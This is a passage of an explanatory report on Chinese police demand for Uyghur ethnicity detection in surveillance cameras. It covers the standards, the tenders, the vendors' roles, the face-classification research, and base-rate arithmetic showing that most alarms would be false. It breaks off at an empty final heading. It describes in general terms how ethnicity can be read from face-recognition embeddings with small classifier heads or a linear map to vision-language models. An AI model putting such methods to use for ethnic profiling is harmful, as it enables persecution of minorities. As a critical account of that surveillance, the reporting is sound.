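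Standards also cite one another. CSPIA's *安全防范人脸抓拍设备技术要求* (2020), a trade association's technical requirements for face-capture devices, lists GA/T 1400.3 as an essential reference. Shaanxi requires all face analysis to comply with GA/T 1400.3. Beijing Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical requirements for intelligent application adaptation of video and image sensing*, a draft that cites standards from 2025, still takes codes for vehicle colours and number plates from the 2017 standard. City governments can also give direct orders. The covering notice to Nanjing Video Office's *南京市公共安全视频监控建设联网共享技术导则* (2018), a guideline on linking the city's cameras, instructs member agencies to carry out the guideline.

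Citing the standard doesn't make an optional field compulsory, because a product that leaves the field blank still complies. A buyer who wants the ethnicity field filled in has to require that in the tender.

### The tenders

In November 2019, IPVM listed 12 government projects that required Uyghur detection, dated from January 2018 to October 2019. They came from 11 provinces and province-level cities, none of them Xinjiang.

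Gansu's provincial police, the first buyer on the list, wanted software that would label each captured face with age, gender and ethnicity, with Han and Uyghur as the ethnicities. The intermediate court in Yulin, a city in the southern region of Guangxi, required its face-analysis system to distinguish the same two groups. In Suqian, in the eastern province of Jiangsu, the specification for a refit of old housing estates covered the age, ethnicity and gender of passers-by, whether they wore glasses and, as a separate item, whether they were Uyghur. (IPVM lists the Suqian buyer as the police of Jingbian County, which is in Shaanxi and appears elsewhere on the list, so this looks like a copying error.) In Qingdao, the buyer was a company of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, which was upgrading the security system for its guards.

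Copying would explain why the requirement for a Uyghur label appeared in places with no obvious use for it, such as a court in Guangxi and a housing estate in Jiangsu. The Suqian wording includes both "ethnicity" and "Uyghurs", as if somebody had joined two lists without checking for overlap. Some local official may still have had a reason to ask for the label.

It is less clear how common such tenders were. Healy calls them commonplace, and IPVM was almost certain that it had missed some, because many tender documents don't stay online for long. But China has nearly 3,000 counties and urban districts, and local governments in Xinjiang alone published thousands of security tenders from the start of 2017, according to GPS Daily's *Chinese firms cash in on Xinjiang's growing police state*. Twelve projects show that the requirement had spread widely, but not what share of buyers included it.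 In an article carried by Nordot, Björn Alpermann, a Xinjiang specialist at the University of Würzburg, reached the same view as Healy from the spread of a set of tenders across the country. His own research project had found comparable evidence, which matters because so much of the other evidence comes from IPVM.

Police have also bought tools that single out Uyghurs without relying on a face. IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* describes a police tender for a system that would map Uyghur students by latitude and longitude when they entered certain "prevention and control" zones. Demand also grew quickly for software that sorts the data police hold on residents. Reuters found at least 50 tenders for such software in four years, 32 of them in 2021, as BusinessWorld reported. One buyer was the police of Ngawa, a prefecture in Sichuan where an ethnicity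 label would tell officers little because most residents are Tibetan. Their tender, quoted in Taipei Times (2022), doesn't name an ethnic group and gives the purpose as political security and social stability.

### The companies that helped write the lists

Companies help write technical standards in most countries because they know what equipment can do, and the list of companies on the front page doesn't show which parts each one wrote. In its defence, Dahua told Asher-Schapiro that it had played no part in writing the database section, where the ethnic groups appear. But GA/T 1400.3 is the database part of a larger standard, and IPVM named Dahua as a co-author of that part. If Dahua was talking about the same document, either Dahua or IPVM is wrong. Hikvision answered the same report with a general statement about respecting human rights and didn't dispute its role.

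The provincial police department proposed the Shaanxi standard, administers it and has the final say on how it is interpreted. The drafting group also included two city police bureaus, a university and several companies, among them Dahua and SenseTime's Xi'an subsidiary. By then Dahua had publicly promised never to develop products aimed at a specific ethnic group. The standard doesn't literally break that promise, because its ethnicity field can hold any group.

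Skin-colour analysis has met less resistance than ethnicity detection. According to *Dahua's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan* (Setiwaldi, 2023), a briefing for the advocacy group Uyghur Human Rights Project, Dahua confirmed that it sells skin-colour analysis and called it "a basic feature of a smart security solution". Dahua's engineers could cite the ministry's own standards in support. In October 2022, IPVM found four Dahua camera models whose listed face attributes included race, skin colour and "Xinjiang/Tibet". Dahua said the listing was outdated.

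### The Xinjiang business

Police spent most freely in Xinjiang. Surveillance spending there nearly doubled in 2017, to $8.8 billion, according to South China Morning Post's *China's hi-tech police state in fractious Xinjiang a boon for security firms*. Dahua's largest contract was in Yarkant County, where it agreed to build and run a surveillance network and several police stations for about $686 million. Healy calculates that this is $807 for each of the county's 850,000 residents. Hikvision won at least five security contracts in the region in 2017, worth 1.85 billion yuan (just under $300 million). One, in Moyu County, put face-recognition cameras at the entrances of 967 mosques. Another, in Pishan County, included a re-education centre and runs until 2040.

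Setiwaldi, citing IPVM's 2018 research, gives a published total of 7 billion yuan, or $1 billion, for Hikvision and Dahua together, while Healy attributes nearly $1 billion to Dahua alone. The gap is smaller than it looks because subtracting Hikvision's 1.85 billion yuan leaves Dahua with around $750 million, and Healy was writing three years later.

Neither Healy nor Setiwaldi ties any of these contracts to ethnicity detection, but both show how closely the companies worked with the customer. Under the usual terms, a company designs, finances and builds the system, then operates it for years before handing it over. Hikvision has said that it doesn't know or control how its technology is used in Xinjiang, which is an odd claim from a company that operates such systems.

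The image-labelling jobs advertised in Urumqi also date from this period. IPVM matched the address in the postings to a paramilitary police camp visible in satellite pictures. Hikvision said the work was for commercial customers, but that doesn't explain why the staff would be housed at the camp. What they were to label remains unknown.

### Did vendors answer the demand or create it?

Healy regards Uyghur detection as a result of state policy, and much of the record supports this view. The ministry's drafters wrote "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" into their own document, and police proposed the Shaanxi standard. Hikvision is also hardly independent of the buyer. The advocacy group UHRP (2023), Setiwaldi's publisher, describes the company as state-founded, state-controlled and heavily subsidised. Hikvision's controlling shareholder, the state-owned electronics group CETC, reportedly helped design the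 Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the police database in Xinjiang.

The dates complicate this account. Megvii's software passed its "Uyghur alert" test on Huawei's equipment on 8 January 2018, the same month as the earliest tender on IPVM's list and weeks after December 2017, when Healy says the draft came to light. Megvii must have started work before that. Police in Xinjiang may have asked for the function privately, or an earlier tender may have disappeared, but the company may also have built the function first and buyers then added it to their lists.

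Vendors certainly promoted ethnicity detection. On its 2019 camera page, Hikvision promised to recognise ethnicity and other attributes "with an accuracy rate of no less than 90%". This is worded like a buyer's requirement, and an official could have copied it straight into a tender. Some specifications do seem to be based on a particular product. IPVM's *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent* reports at least eight police projects that named the chips as well as the Uyghur function.

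Most plausibly, the category came from police, because hardly anyone else wanted to know whether a passer-by was Uyghur, and vendors then spread it to other customers. They made detection cheap and added it to general products, including Alibaba's service for screening web content, so it reached customers who may never have thought to ask for it.

It is harder to say how free the vendors were to refuse. Ethnicity was optional in at least some of the standards, so a company could have left it out, still met those standards, and lost only the tenders that specified it. Even Hikvision's five Xinjiang contracts, which ran for years, had a total value of about 3 per cent of its revenue for 2020 alone. But the state was Hikvision's controlling shareholder, and the company's managers may not have thought they could refuse. By contrast, Dahua's founder and his wife control their company, which advertised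 "real-time Uyghur warnings" to the police.

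## Which ordinary research made ethnicity detection possible?

When police in China began asking for a "Uyghur" label, computer scientists had been publishing ways to sort faces by race for about twenty years. Most had other uses in mind, such as more reliable identity checks, statistics about shoppers, or computers that adapt to their users. Their methods were general, so a vendor that already estimated age and gender could add an ethnicity category without inventing a new technique.

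### Sorting faces to match them better

In the 1990s the US Department of Defense sponsored FERET, a large set of face photographs that let developers compare face recognition systems on the same pictures. The people photographed differed in sex and descent, so researchers could also use the set to train software to tell these groups apart. Srinivas Gutta, Harry Wechsler and Jonathon Phillips published a classifier for gender and ethnic origin in 1998.

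Xiaoguang Lu and Anil Jain of Michigan State University took up a simpler version of the problem in 2004, with two categories, Asian and non-Asian, and 2,630 photographs of 263 people. Their method, linear discriminant analysis, gives every pixel a weight and adds up the weighted pixels to get one score per face. It chooses the weights *w* that make this ratio as large as possible:

J(w) = (m₁ − m₂)² / (s₁² + s₂²)

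m₁ and m₂ are the average scores of the two groups, and s₁² and s₂² measure how widely the scores vary within each group. A large ratio means that the groups are far apart and overlap little. Lu and Jain wanted to use the result to improve face recognition by lowering the match score when two faces seemed to differ in ethnicity. They argued that the classifier could help with this even if it was imperfect.

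Jain's group called traits such as height, gender and ethnicity "soft biometrics". These traits can't identify anyone on their own, but they can help to decide between candidates. If a fingerprint reader finds two people who match about equally well, and one is much taller, a height sensor at the door can show which of them is there. *Integrating Faces, Fingerprints, and Soft Biometric Traits for User Recognition* (Jain et al., 2004) tested the idea on 263 users. Soft traits improved recognition significantly, but only when they added information that the face and fingerprint lacked. Ethnicity may not meet that condition, because a classifier usually infers it from the same photograph that the face matcher uses.

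Companies, by contrast, were interested in market research, because a shop could estimate its visitors' age, gender and race without interviewing them. Some developers also proposed using the same classification for access control.

By 2014 there was enough of this work for a 27-page survey in one of the field's leading journals. *Learning race from face* (Fu, He and Hou, 2014) reviewed the features, algorithms and face databases that researchers had used and suggested directions for further research. It listed surveillance among the applications, along with security, defence, human-computer interaction and biometric identification, three years before the Ministry of Public Security drafted its "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" standard.

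The categories were also getting narrower. *A Facial Feature Discovery Framework for Race Classification Using Deep Learning* (2021) lists results from earlier studies. One classifier separated Asian from non-Asian faces in the FERET face dataset with 82.5 per cent accuracy. Another reached 98.6 per cent on three groups that its developers still called "Caucasian, Mongolian, and Negroid", terms from discredited racial anthropology. A third sorted faces into "Vietnamese and others" with 88.87 per cent accuracy.

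*Do They All Look the Same?* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the University of Rochester, describes a neural network trained to tell Chinese, Japanese and Korean faces apart. The network was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for people and 33 per cent for guessing. But the labels recorded nationality, and the traits that best distinguished the groups included fringes and smiling, which have more to do with fashion and manners than with descent. The network had probably learned in part how people in the three countries like to look in photographs. The paper suggests applications ranging from tourism and online shopping to criminal justice and "even counter-terrorism". It presents the work as a complement to existing commercial services, including Megvii's platform, Face++.

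### One network, many columns

Deep learning made these classifiers much easier to extend. Earlier classifiers depended on measurements that researchers had designed for a single task. A deep neural network learns its own measurements from many labelled pictures, and the same measurements can serve several tasks.

Researchers built datasets that resemble spreadsheets, with a row for each picture and a column for each trait. CelebA, a face dataset from 2015, has more than 200,000 pictures of over 10,000 celebrities and 40 yes-or-no columns for traits such as eyeglasses, hats, moustaches and smiles. PETA, from 2014, covers whole pedestrians, because street cameras often film people from too far away to show their faces clearly. It has 19,000 pictures and 61 yes-or-no columns for traits such as gender, clothing and bags. Both datasets came from a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong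 Kong led by Tang Xiaoou, who co-founded SenseTime in 2014.

Neither has a column for ethnicity, but Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) does. LFW is a set of about 13,000 photographs that became a standard test of face recognition. Neeraj Kumar and colleagues at Columbia University added up to 73 attributes to it, four of which are Asian, White, Black and Indian. They wanted to verify identities more reliably and to let people search for pictures by description.

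The usual way to learn many columns at once is to share one network among them. A picture *x* goes through the network *f*, which produces an embedding:

z = f(x)

Each attribute *a* then gets a small classifier of its own, a table of weights W_a with one row per category. Multiplying the embedding by a row gives that category's score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

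p_a = softmax(W_a z), where the probability of category k is e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K))

With two categories, this reduces to the formula for the optician's glasses detector. During training, each attribute contributes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that its classifier gave to the correct category. The computer adds up the penalties and adjusts all the weights, including those in the shared network, to make the total smaller:

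L = L_age + L_gender + L_glasses + …

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.5 to a woman's correct age band, 0.8 to her gender and 0.9 to her glasses. The three penalties are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, which total 1.02. Age accounts for most of the total, so it has the most room for improvement. If the developer adds ethnicity and the network gives 0.6 to the correct group, the total rises by 0.51 to 1.53, and the training procedure stays the same.

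So adding ethnicity technically takes only labels, one more weight table and one more term in the sum. For an embedding of 512 numbers and two categories, the new table has 1,024 weights, while the network underneath typically has tens of millions. The vendors' manuals fit this design, listing ethnicity beside age, gender, glasses and beard. The calculation is the same for an ethnic group as for a hat, so a developer meets no technical obstacle to adding ethnicity, even though it makes the product quite different.

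### Is ethnicity detection a separate technology?

Healy told the Uyghur Tribunal that it is. If the estimate of thousands of Uyghur faces and thousands of hours is right, even a company with an excellent face recognition network would have to start almost from scratch.

Researchers have tested something close to this by training a small classifier to predict other traits from the embeddings of a network that has learned only to tell individuals apart. They leave the network itself unchanged. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) did this for 113 attributes, using embeddings from two widely used face recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace. Their classifier followed the shared design, with a common first stage, a branch for each attribute and equal weight for every penalty. It predicted 74 of the attributes well, but 35 of those only after they set aside the half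 of the pictures on which it was least sure.

The table gives some of the results on LFW as balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on people who have the trait and on people who don't, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| White | 97.4% | 73.6% |
| Asian | 95.5% | 66.2% |
| Black | 95.3% | 63.2% |
| Indian | 85.2% | 50.2% |
| Senior | 99.6% | 83.9% |
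| Eyeglasses | 96.1% | 90.0% |

Race was about as easy to predict from FaceNet's representations of faces as whether someone wore glasses, although nobody had trained the network to recognise either. The figures probably overstate the classifier's accuracy, because LFW's attribute labels came from other software and Terhörst and colleagues discarded 51.7 per cent of them as too uncertain, which left the clearer cases.

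Results for ArcFace were much worse, and for "Indian" the classifier did no better than chance. Terhörst and colleagues warned that this did not show the information was missing, because the classifier might have had too few examples to detect it. They expected more training data to improve the ArcFace results.

Later work supports them. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, trained four kinds of classifier on ArcFace embeddings, using a dataset of 3.1 million images, and tested them on people who weren't in it. The best sorted faces into African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian with 90.0 per cent balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 25. The classifier did need to be more than a simple weighted sum of the embedding's values. On gender, the only trait for which they compared the two, a linear probe reached 65.1 per cent and a small neural network 95.8.

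A network trained to recognise individuals also learns ethnicity, partly because of anatomy. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) points out that members of a demographic group share some of the relative positions of facial landmarks, such as the width of the nose, so a network that uses these to tell people apart will place members of the group near one another. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) treated each race as a cluster of ArcFace embeddings and found that the African cluster was especially distinct. *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (2022) also found that African faces were much less similar to those of other groups, while every other group had at least one close neighbour.

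In principle, an embedding good enough to identify a person also determines their ethnicity, provided each person has one ethnicity on record. Öztürk and colleagues state this in terms of entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty. If an embedding R identifies people perfectly, no uncertainty remains about the ethnicity label C, so H(C | R) = 0. If R revealed nothing about ethnicity, H(C | R) would equal H(C), the uncertainty before anyone saw the face, which is greater than zero whenever there is more than one group. An embedding therefore can't both identify people perfectly and reveal nothing about their ethnicity.

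That argument also covers the trivial case in which someone recognises the person and looks up their ethnicity in a list, so it doesn't by itself imply that a classifier can label strangers, as a police camera would need to. Labelling strangers depends on the clusters, and the evidence for it is the 90 per cent result on unseen people.

Öztürk and colleagues then tried to remove the ethnicity information. At a setting where the system wrongly accepted one false pair in a thousand, it recognised 97.6 per cent of genuine pairs without removal, and 79.6 per cent once ethnicity prediction was close to guessing. Even then, classifiers trained on data closer to the test set could predict ethnicity somewhat better than chance. Researchers have also altered the race and gender features in face images while keeping the identity recognisable, so these features can be at least partly separated from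 identity. But a company that sells accurate face recognition probably has demographic information in its embeddings, whether it wants it or not.

A paper from September 2026 goes further and dispenses with the ethnicity labels. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, connected ordinary face recognition models to vision-language models, which place pictures and text in the same embedding space. They passed 16,593 face photographs through both kinds of model, which gave them pairs of embeddings *a* and *c* for the same picture. Then they looked for the single table of numbers W that best turns one into the other (leaving out a step that centres the data):

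W* = the W that minimises Σ ‖aW − c‖²

This takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor. A user can then type a description and get back the stored faces that best match it.

Rubab and colleagues tried nine queries about age, gender and ethnicity, and scored the rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every matching face ranks above all the others. The best converted embeddings scored 0.765, against 0.767 for the vision-language model working directly from the photographs and about 0.28 for embeddings without the conversion. The score is an average over all nine queries, so the results for ethnicity could be weaker. The conversion used no demographic labels. The vision-language model had already learned what the words mean from pictures and captions, so it could apply them to faces without labelled examples, which developers call zero-shot classification.

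Healy's claim is partly right. Ethnicity detection does have its own output, labels and test, but these experiments contradict the idea that the engineering is separate. A company with a face recognition network has already done most of the work.

The need for thousands of faces is plausible, at least for a category as specific as "Uyghur", which none of the embedding studies included. Most of their groups cover whole continents. The estimate of thousands of hours is harder to believe, because at ten seconds a face, 1,000 hours of labelling covers 360,000 faces, far more than a small classifier on top of an already trained network should need. The estimate makes more sense if most of the time goes into finding the faces. A company working with police might have been able to skip that step too by using identity records, though no public document shows that a vendor trained on them.

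### Research on the faces of Chinese minorities

Some academics studied China's minorities directly. Much of the published work came from Dalian Minzu University, which teaches students from ethnic minorities in the country's north-east. Researchers there presented a paper on extracting ethnic features from faces as early as 2010.

In early 2018, Wang, Zhang and colleagues described a face database of three ethnic groups, Zhuang, Uyghur and Korean, in *Research of Face Ethnic Features from Manifold Structure*. They wanted to know whether facial measurements form patterns that correspond to ethnic group, and said the work was meant to contribute to face analysis and physical anthropology, the study of human bodily variation. China's main state fund for natural science paid for it. The anthropological aim is plausible, since Chinese physical anthropologists had long been measuring the faces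 of different ethnic groups. But the paper also cites the survey by Fu, He and Hou and a study of soft biometrics for sorting people in surveillance video, so the team knew the method could also be used for surveillance.

The paper that caused a scandal, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2018), came out later that year. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a database of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces. Coda Story reports that they took over 7,000 photographs of 300 students at Dalian. IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* reports that 100 students came from each group, all aged 18 to 22 and photographed in ideal light. The best accuracy was 78 per cent, which is low for three groups under studio conditions.

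The paper suggests that its results may help anthropologists study how facial features evolve. Another sentence in it, quoted by Kirsty Needham of Reuters, describes "great application potential" for face recognition at borders, in customs and in public security, the usual Chinese term for policing. The Chinese government funded this study as well.

One of the findings supports Healy's case. The facial regions that best predicted ethnicity were "not suitable for general face recognition", so the two tasks rely on somewhat different parts of the face. The finding also undercuts the defence that the publisher, Wiley, gave in November 2019. Wiley said that facial recognition research had relied mostly on white subjects and "is enriched by expanding beyond white, Caucasian subjects". IPVM correctly objected that the paper was about recognising ethnicity, not people.

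The strongest complaint concerned the students, whose consent form didn't tell them that the study would be used to identify particular ethnic groups. Curtin University in Australia, where one author worked, found that the author had neither obtained the students' informed consent nor sought the required ethical approval. The journal later published an expression of concern.

There is no public evidence that a company used the Dalian photographs or methods, and Megvii already had a working "Uyghur alert" by January 2018. The vendors also needed this research less than the outcry suggests. In the first paper, the Dalian team used measured distances, angles and proportions between points on the face, an older approach than the deep networks that companies such as Megvii were selling. General attribute research, which drew no outcry, would have been more useful to them.

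### The labels that find bias can train a detector

Wiley's defence was a poor fit for that paper, but it drew on an argument that is sound elsewhere. Suppose an airport checks 10,000 travellers with face recognition. The system fails for 1 per cent of the 9,000 who belong to the majority and for 10 per cent of the 1,000 who belong to a minority. The airport may be satisfied with the overall failure rate of 1.9 per cent. It needs to know which travellers belong to the minority to discover that the system fails ten times as often for them.

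Kimmo Kärkkäinen and Jungseock Joo built FairFace, a dataset of about 108,000 face photographs balanced across seven race groups and labelled for race, gender and age. Another dataset, Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), sorts faces into African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian groups so that developers can compare the accuracy of face recognition for each.

Such labels have led to real findings that researchers couldn't have made with unlabelled pictures. In *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, researchers trained models on different mixtures of races and tested them on RFW. Models trained without African faces did far worse on African faces than on those of any other group. The data also suggested that including equal numbers from every group isn't enough to fix the problem, because picture quality differed between the groups, and a model trained only on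 African faces, which had the best quality, did comparatively well on everyone else.

But a face with a race label is also a training example for ethnicity detection. FairFace comes with a trained race classifier, which is an ethnicity detector by any ordinary definition, and auditors use it. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), for example, audits eight image generators and uses the classifier to examine how far racial groups overlap in appearance. Öztürk and colleagues similarly used RFW to measure how well an attacker can infer ethnicity. Their method for hiding ethnicity trains an ethnicity classifier and then alters the embeddings until the classifier fails, so it needs the labels too.

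People who favour publishing such datasets can reply that the categories are too broad to be much use to police looking for Uyghurs. The police have better data anyway, while outside researchers who want to expose a biased product often have nothing else. This reply is convincing for the Chinese cases but weaker for a small company or a private landlord, who has no identity records and could download a labelled dataset or a finished classifier. Some customers also want broad categories, as Tiandy's list of races suggests.

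Critics of this research tend to argue that researchers share responsibility for how their work is used. Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven who campaigned for the retraction of the Dalian paper, told IPVM that calling technology neutral and leaving the consequences to its users is "moral disengagement". Moreau was talking about models that track Uyghurs and Tibetans. His argument is harder to apply to FairFace, because refusing to collect race labels also harms the people whom an unaudited system wrongly rejects or, worse, wrongly matches to a suspect.

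The labels are less reliable than either side tends to assume. In the audit of image generators, volunteers chose a race for each face, and they agreed with the intended label less often for Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian faces than for the others. An auditor who relies on such labels may mistake a classifier's errors for bias in the generator, and police who relied on them would stop the wrong people.

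How much ethnicity labels help someone build a detector depends on how narrow the categories are and who holds the pictures. An auditor needs labels only for a test set, which the developers being tested never have to see. The US standards agency NIST already evaluates face recognition on images that it doesn't release. This keeps the labels away from people who would train a detector, but outsiders have to trust NIST's results and can't run their own tests.

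The dilemma is worse for the Uyghurs, and this arrangement can't solve it. To find out whether a Chinese face recognition system misidentifies them more often than Han Chinese, someone would have to collect thousands of labelled Uyghur faces, the same collection that Healy thought a detector would need. Uyghurs also may not want the errors fixed. A wrong match can put an innocent person in front of the police, but so can a correct one in a region where the police have detained people for praying.

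## How accurate is ethnicity detection, and what harm does it do?

No independent test of any vendor's Uyghur detection is public, so nobody outside the companies and their customers knows how often it is right. The published figures are for research classifiers, free tools and one commercial product that sorted faces into broad racial groups. Accuracy is almost perfect on posed portraits of people from different continents and about 75 per cent on closely related groups. Even if police in eastern China used a detector more accurate than most of these, nearly all its alarms would be false, because so few of the people passing their cameras are Uyghur.

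### Published accuracy

Accuracy is the share of faces for which a classifier's answer matches the label. It depends heavily on the pictures and on how much the groups differ in appearance. *Learned Features are better for Ethnicity Classification* (2017) tested a neural network on posed portraits from FERET. In *Transfer Learning-Based Ethnicity Recognition Using Arbitrary Images Captured Through Diverse Imaging Sensors*, Soudbakhsh, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on a public face collection and tested it on celebrity photographs from another source. In *Facial Soft Biometrics for Recognition in the Wild*, Gonzalez-Sosa, Fierrez and colleagues (2018) ran Megvii's Face++ on the news photographs of LFW. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) reports the accuracy of DeepFace, a widely used free tool, on the varied photographs of the FairFace dataset. The table also includes the Rochester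 and Dalian studies of closely related groups.

| Pictures | Categories | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posed portraits | Asian, Black, White | 98.5% to 100%, depending on the group | *Learned Features are better for Ethnicity Classification* |
| News photographs | Asian, Black, White | 87.4% | Gonzalez-Sosa and colleagues |
| Celebrity photographs | Asian, Black, Indian, White | 75% at most | Soudbakhsh and colleagues |
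| Varied photographs | Six broad groups | 68% | *Unmasking LAION-5B* |
| Labelled by nationality | Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 75% | Wang and colleagues, Rochester |
| Studio photographs of students | Uyghur, Tibetan, Korean | 78% | Dalian study |
| Street footage | Uyghur, non-Uyghur | No independent test | None |

Tests on posed portraits overstate the software's accuracy. *DeepEthnic* (2019), which reviews two decades of research, cautions that the high scores seem limited to laboratory conditions. Soudbakhsh and colleagues' best network scored 87 per cent on pictures from the collection that supplied its training data, and at least 12 points less on the new ones. Its accuracy for single groups ranged from 51 per cent to over 90. Celebrity photographs are mostly sharp, so accuracy should be lower with a camera above a dark street. The only evidence from Chinese streets is anecdotal. Two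 of the people who described the police systems to The New York Times in 2019 called them imperfect, and the article, reposted by Best Practice AI, adds that accuracy often depended on lighting and camera position.

Face++ is the only product in the table from a company that also built a "Uyghur alert". It scored 87.4 per cent, less than a program that answered "white" every time would have, because about 90 per cent of the people in the three categories were white. Face++ did classify most of the others correctly, 83.1 per cent of Asian faces and 76.2 per cent of Black faces. The version that Gonzalez-Sosa and colleagues tested had no Uyghur category, so their result doesn't show how well the alert worked.

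The Dalian study is the closest to what police wanted, but its students were all Uyghur, Tibetan or Korean, so it didn't test whether software can pick a Uyghur out of a mostly Han crowd. That may be easier than separating Chinese from Japanese faces, though it may be harder in Xinjiang, where Kazakhs and other Turkic peoples also live.

Vendors' own evidence is thinner, consisting mainly of the blanket claim of 90 per cent accuracy on the Hikvision page that IPVM found and the test that Huawei and Megvii recorded as a pass. Vendors of face recognition can have their software tested independently by NIST, which accepts new versions every four months. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), a presentation by a NIST researcher, lists the agency's benchmarks, which include identity matching, telling twins apart, age estimation and picture quality, but none of them covers ethnicity.

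The 48.7 per cent in Kingsoft's guide is how confident the software was that one sample face was Uyghur, so it isn't an accuracy figure either. At a threshold of 50, like Tiandy's, that face would have counted as non-Uyghur, and at 45 it would have set off an alarm.

### Why most alarms would be wrong

To work out how often a detector's flags are correct, police would need to know both its error rates and the share of passers-by who belong to the minority. Suppose, for illustration, that a system captures a million faces, flags 90 per cent of the minority faces and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. The table compares a city where 0.1 per cent of passers-by belong to the minority with a region where 45 per cent do, about the Uyghur share of Xinjiang's population.

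| | 0.1% minority | 45% minority |
|---|---|---|
| Minority faces | 1,000 | 450,000 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 405,000 |
| Other faces | 999,000 | 550,000 |
| False alarms | 49,950 | 27,500 |
| All alarms | 50,850 | 432,500 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1.8% | 94% |

In general, if b is the minority's share of passers-by, t the share of minority faces that the system flags and f the share of other faces that it flags, then:

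share of alarms that are right = tb / (tb + f(1 − b))

The software is the same in both places, but b is so small in the city that false alarms outnumber correct ones by about 55 to 1. For half of the alarms there to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. A product that classified members of each group correctly 70 per cent of the time, the accuracy the ministry's draft standard required, would raise about 300,000 alarms in the city, of which 700 would be right.

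Confidence scores have the same problem. Suppose a vendor trains and checks its classifier on equal numbers of Uyghur and Han faces, and 99 in 100 of the test faces that score 0.99 are Uyghur. In the city, where one person in a thousand is Uyghur, only about 9 in 100 faces with that score would be Uyghur.

At the example's rates, the 500,000 checks that Sanmenxia ran in a month would have produced about 850 alarms a day, roughly 15 of them correct. The real error rates and the Uyghur share of the city's population aren't public, so the true numbers could be very different. But without a much better detector than the published research suggests, or a second check on each alarm, such as face recognition or an identity card, police there would have had to stop hundreds of people a day or ignore most of the alarms.

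False alarms probably also affect the same people repeatedly. A Han man whose face resembles the pictures labelled "Uyghur" may trigger an alarm at every camera on his way to work. Some vendors' plans look unworkable at such error rates. CloudWalk advertised an alarm for when the number of Uyghurs in a neighbourhood rose from one to six within 20 days. If the system wrongly flagged 5 per cent of non-Uyghurs, 120 Han residents would be enough to produce six false detections.

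Inside Xinjiang, an alarm would usually be right but not very informative, since the system would flag 43 per cent of the people who passed. Officers can't stop nearly half the population for being Uyghur, and at checkpoints they already get a person's ethnicity from the identity card. The label would be more useful combined with other information, such as the time of night or a previous detention, but the system would still miss 45,000 of the 450,000 minority faces.

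### What "accuracy" measures

These calculations assume that every face has a true category, which is questionable. Gonzalez-Sosa and colleagues scored Face++ against labels that one person had given all the photographs. To keep the labels consistent, they gave that person rules: white skin meant Caucasian, black skin meant Black, and "slanted" eyes meant Asian. The 87.4 per cent therefore measures how often Face++ agreed with one annotator applying crude rules.

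Larger datasets use more annotators, but the difficulty remains. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) says that a classifier trained on such a dataset learns the heuristics the dataset's creators used to assign race. Annotators may also give two very similar faces different labels. Neural networks can learn the underlying rule despite a good deal of this noise, so a high score on the same dataset mostly shows that the annotators were fairly consistent.

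Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, describe their own figures as agreement with perceived race, including the 69 per cent that their best foundation model reached on FairFace's seven categories. But they also found that ambiguous labels couldn't explain all the errors. Two models that differed only in their underlying language model misclassified Southeast Asian faces differently. One labelled most of them East Asian, while the other tended to label them Indian or white. If the labels alone were at fault, the two models should have made the same kinds of errors. So some classifiers can reproduce a label more accurately than others, even when the label is somebody's opinion.

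China's police could answer the objection differently, because they have an official ethnicity on record for everyone. For them, an alarm is right if the person's identity card lists them as Uyghur. Accuracy can then be measured, but only as agreement with the official register, where a child of mixed parentage is listed under whichever ethnicity the parents chose.

Officers can stop someone over an arbitrary or mistaken ethnicity label as easily as over a correct one.

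### What set off the alarm

The alarm in the case of Vera Zhou, the student stopped at a shopping mall in 2019, didn't come from an ethnicity detector. In his ChinaFile account, Darren Byler, an anthropologist who had taught at Zhou's university, describes what happened before and after the alarm.

Zhou had returned to Kuytun, in northern Xinjiang, in 2017 to see her boyfriend. Police noticed her using a virtual private network to reach sites such as her university Gmail account. They held her for several months without formal legal proceedings, along with 11 other women from Muslim minorities. They then released her on a kind of probation, under which she couldn't visit other parts of town without permission from the police and her neighbourhood watch unit.

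A former detainee set off an alarm when she scanned her card and face at a mall, because a system linked to the local police detected that she had left her permitted area. She is Hui, a member of a Chinese Muslim group, and could pass as Han, so software that labelled faces "Uyghur" would probably have missed her. Her ethnicity had mattered earlier, when the police were interpreting her internet use, which could count as a sign of religious extremism for a member of a Muslim minority.

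The watch unit's leaders let her go with a warning, but the surveillance had already changed how she lived. She had begun staying at home, knowing that some friends were afraid to be seen with her. A senior police officer had her tutor his children without pay, and she felt she couldn't refuse. She got her passport back after six months under neighbourhood arrest and flew to Seattle that September.

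No published account seems to name a person whom police stopped because a classifier had labelled their face Uyghur. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an officer who acts on such an alarm need not mention it, and the person stopped would only be asked for their papers. Dahua's platform was designed to send police a report automatically, and anyone they then identified could face the same records and restrictions as Zhou.

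### "It only assists officers"

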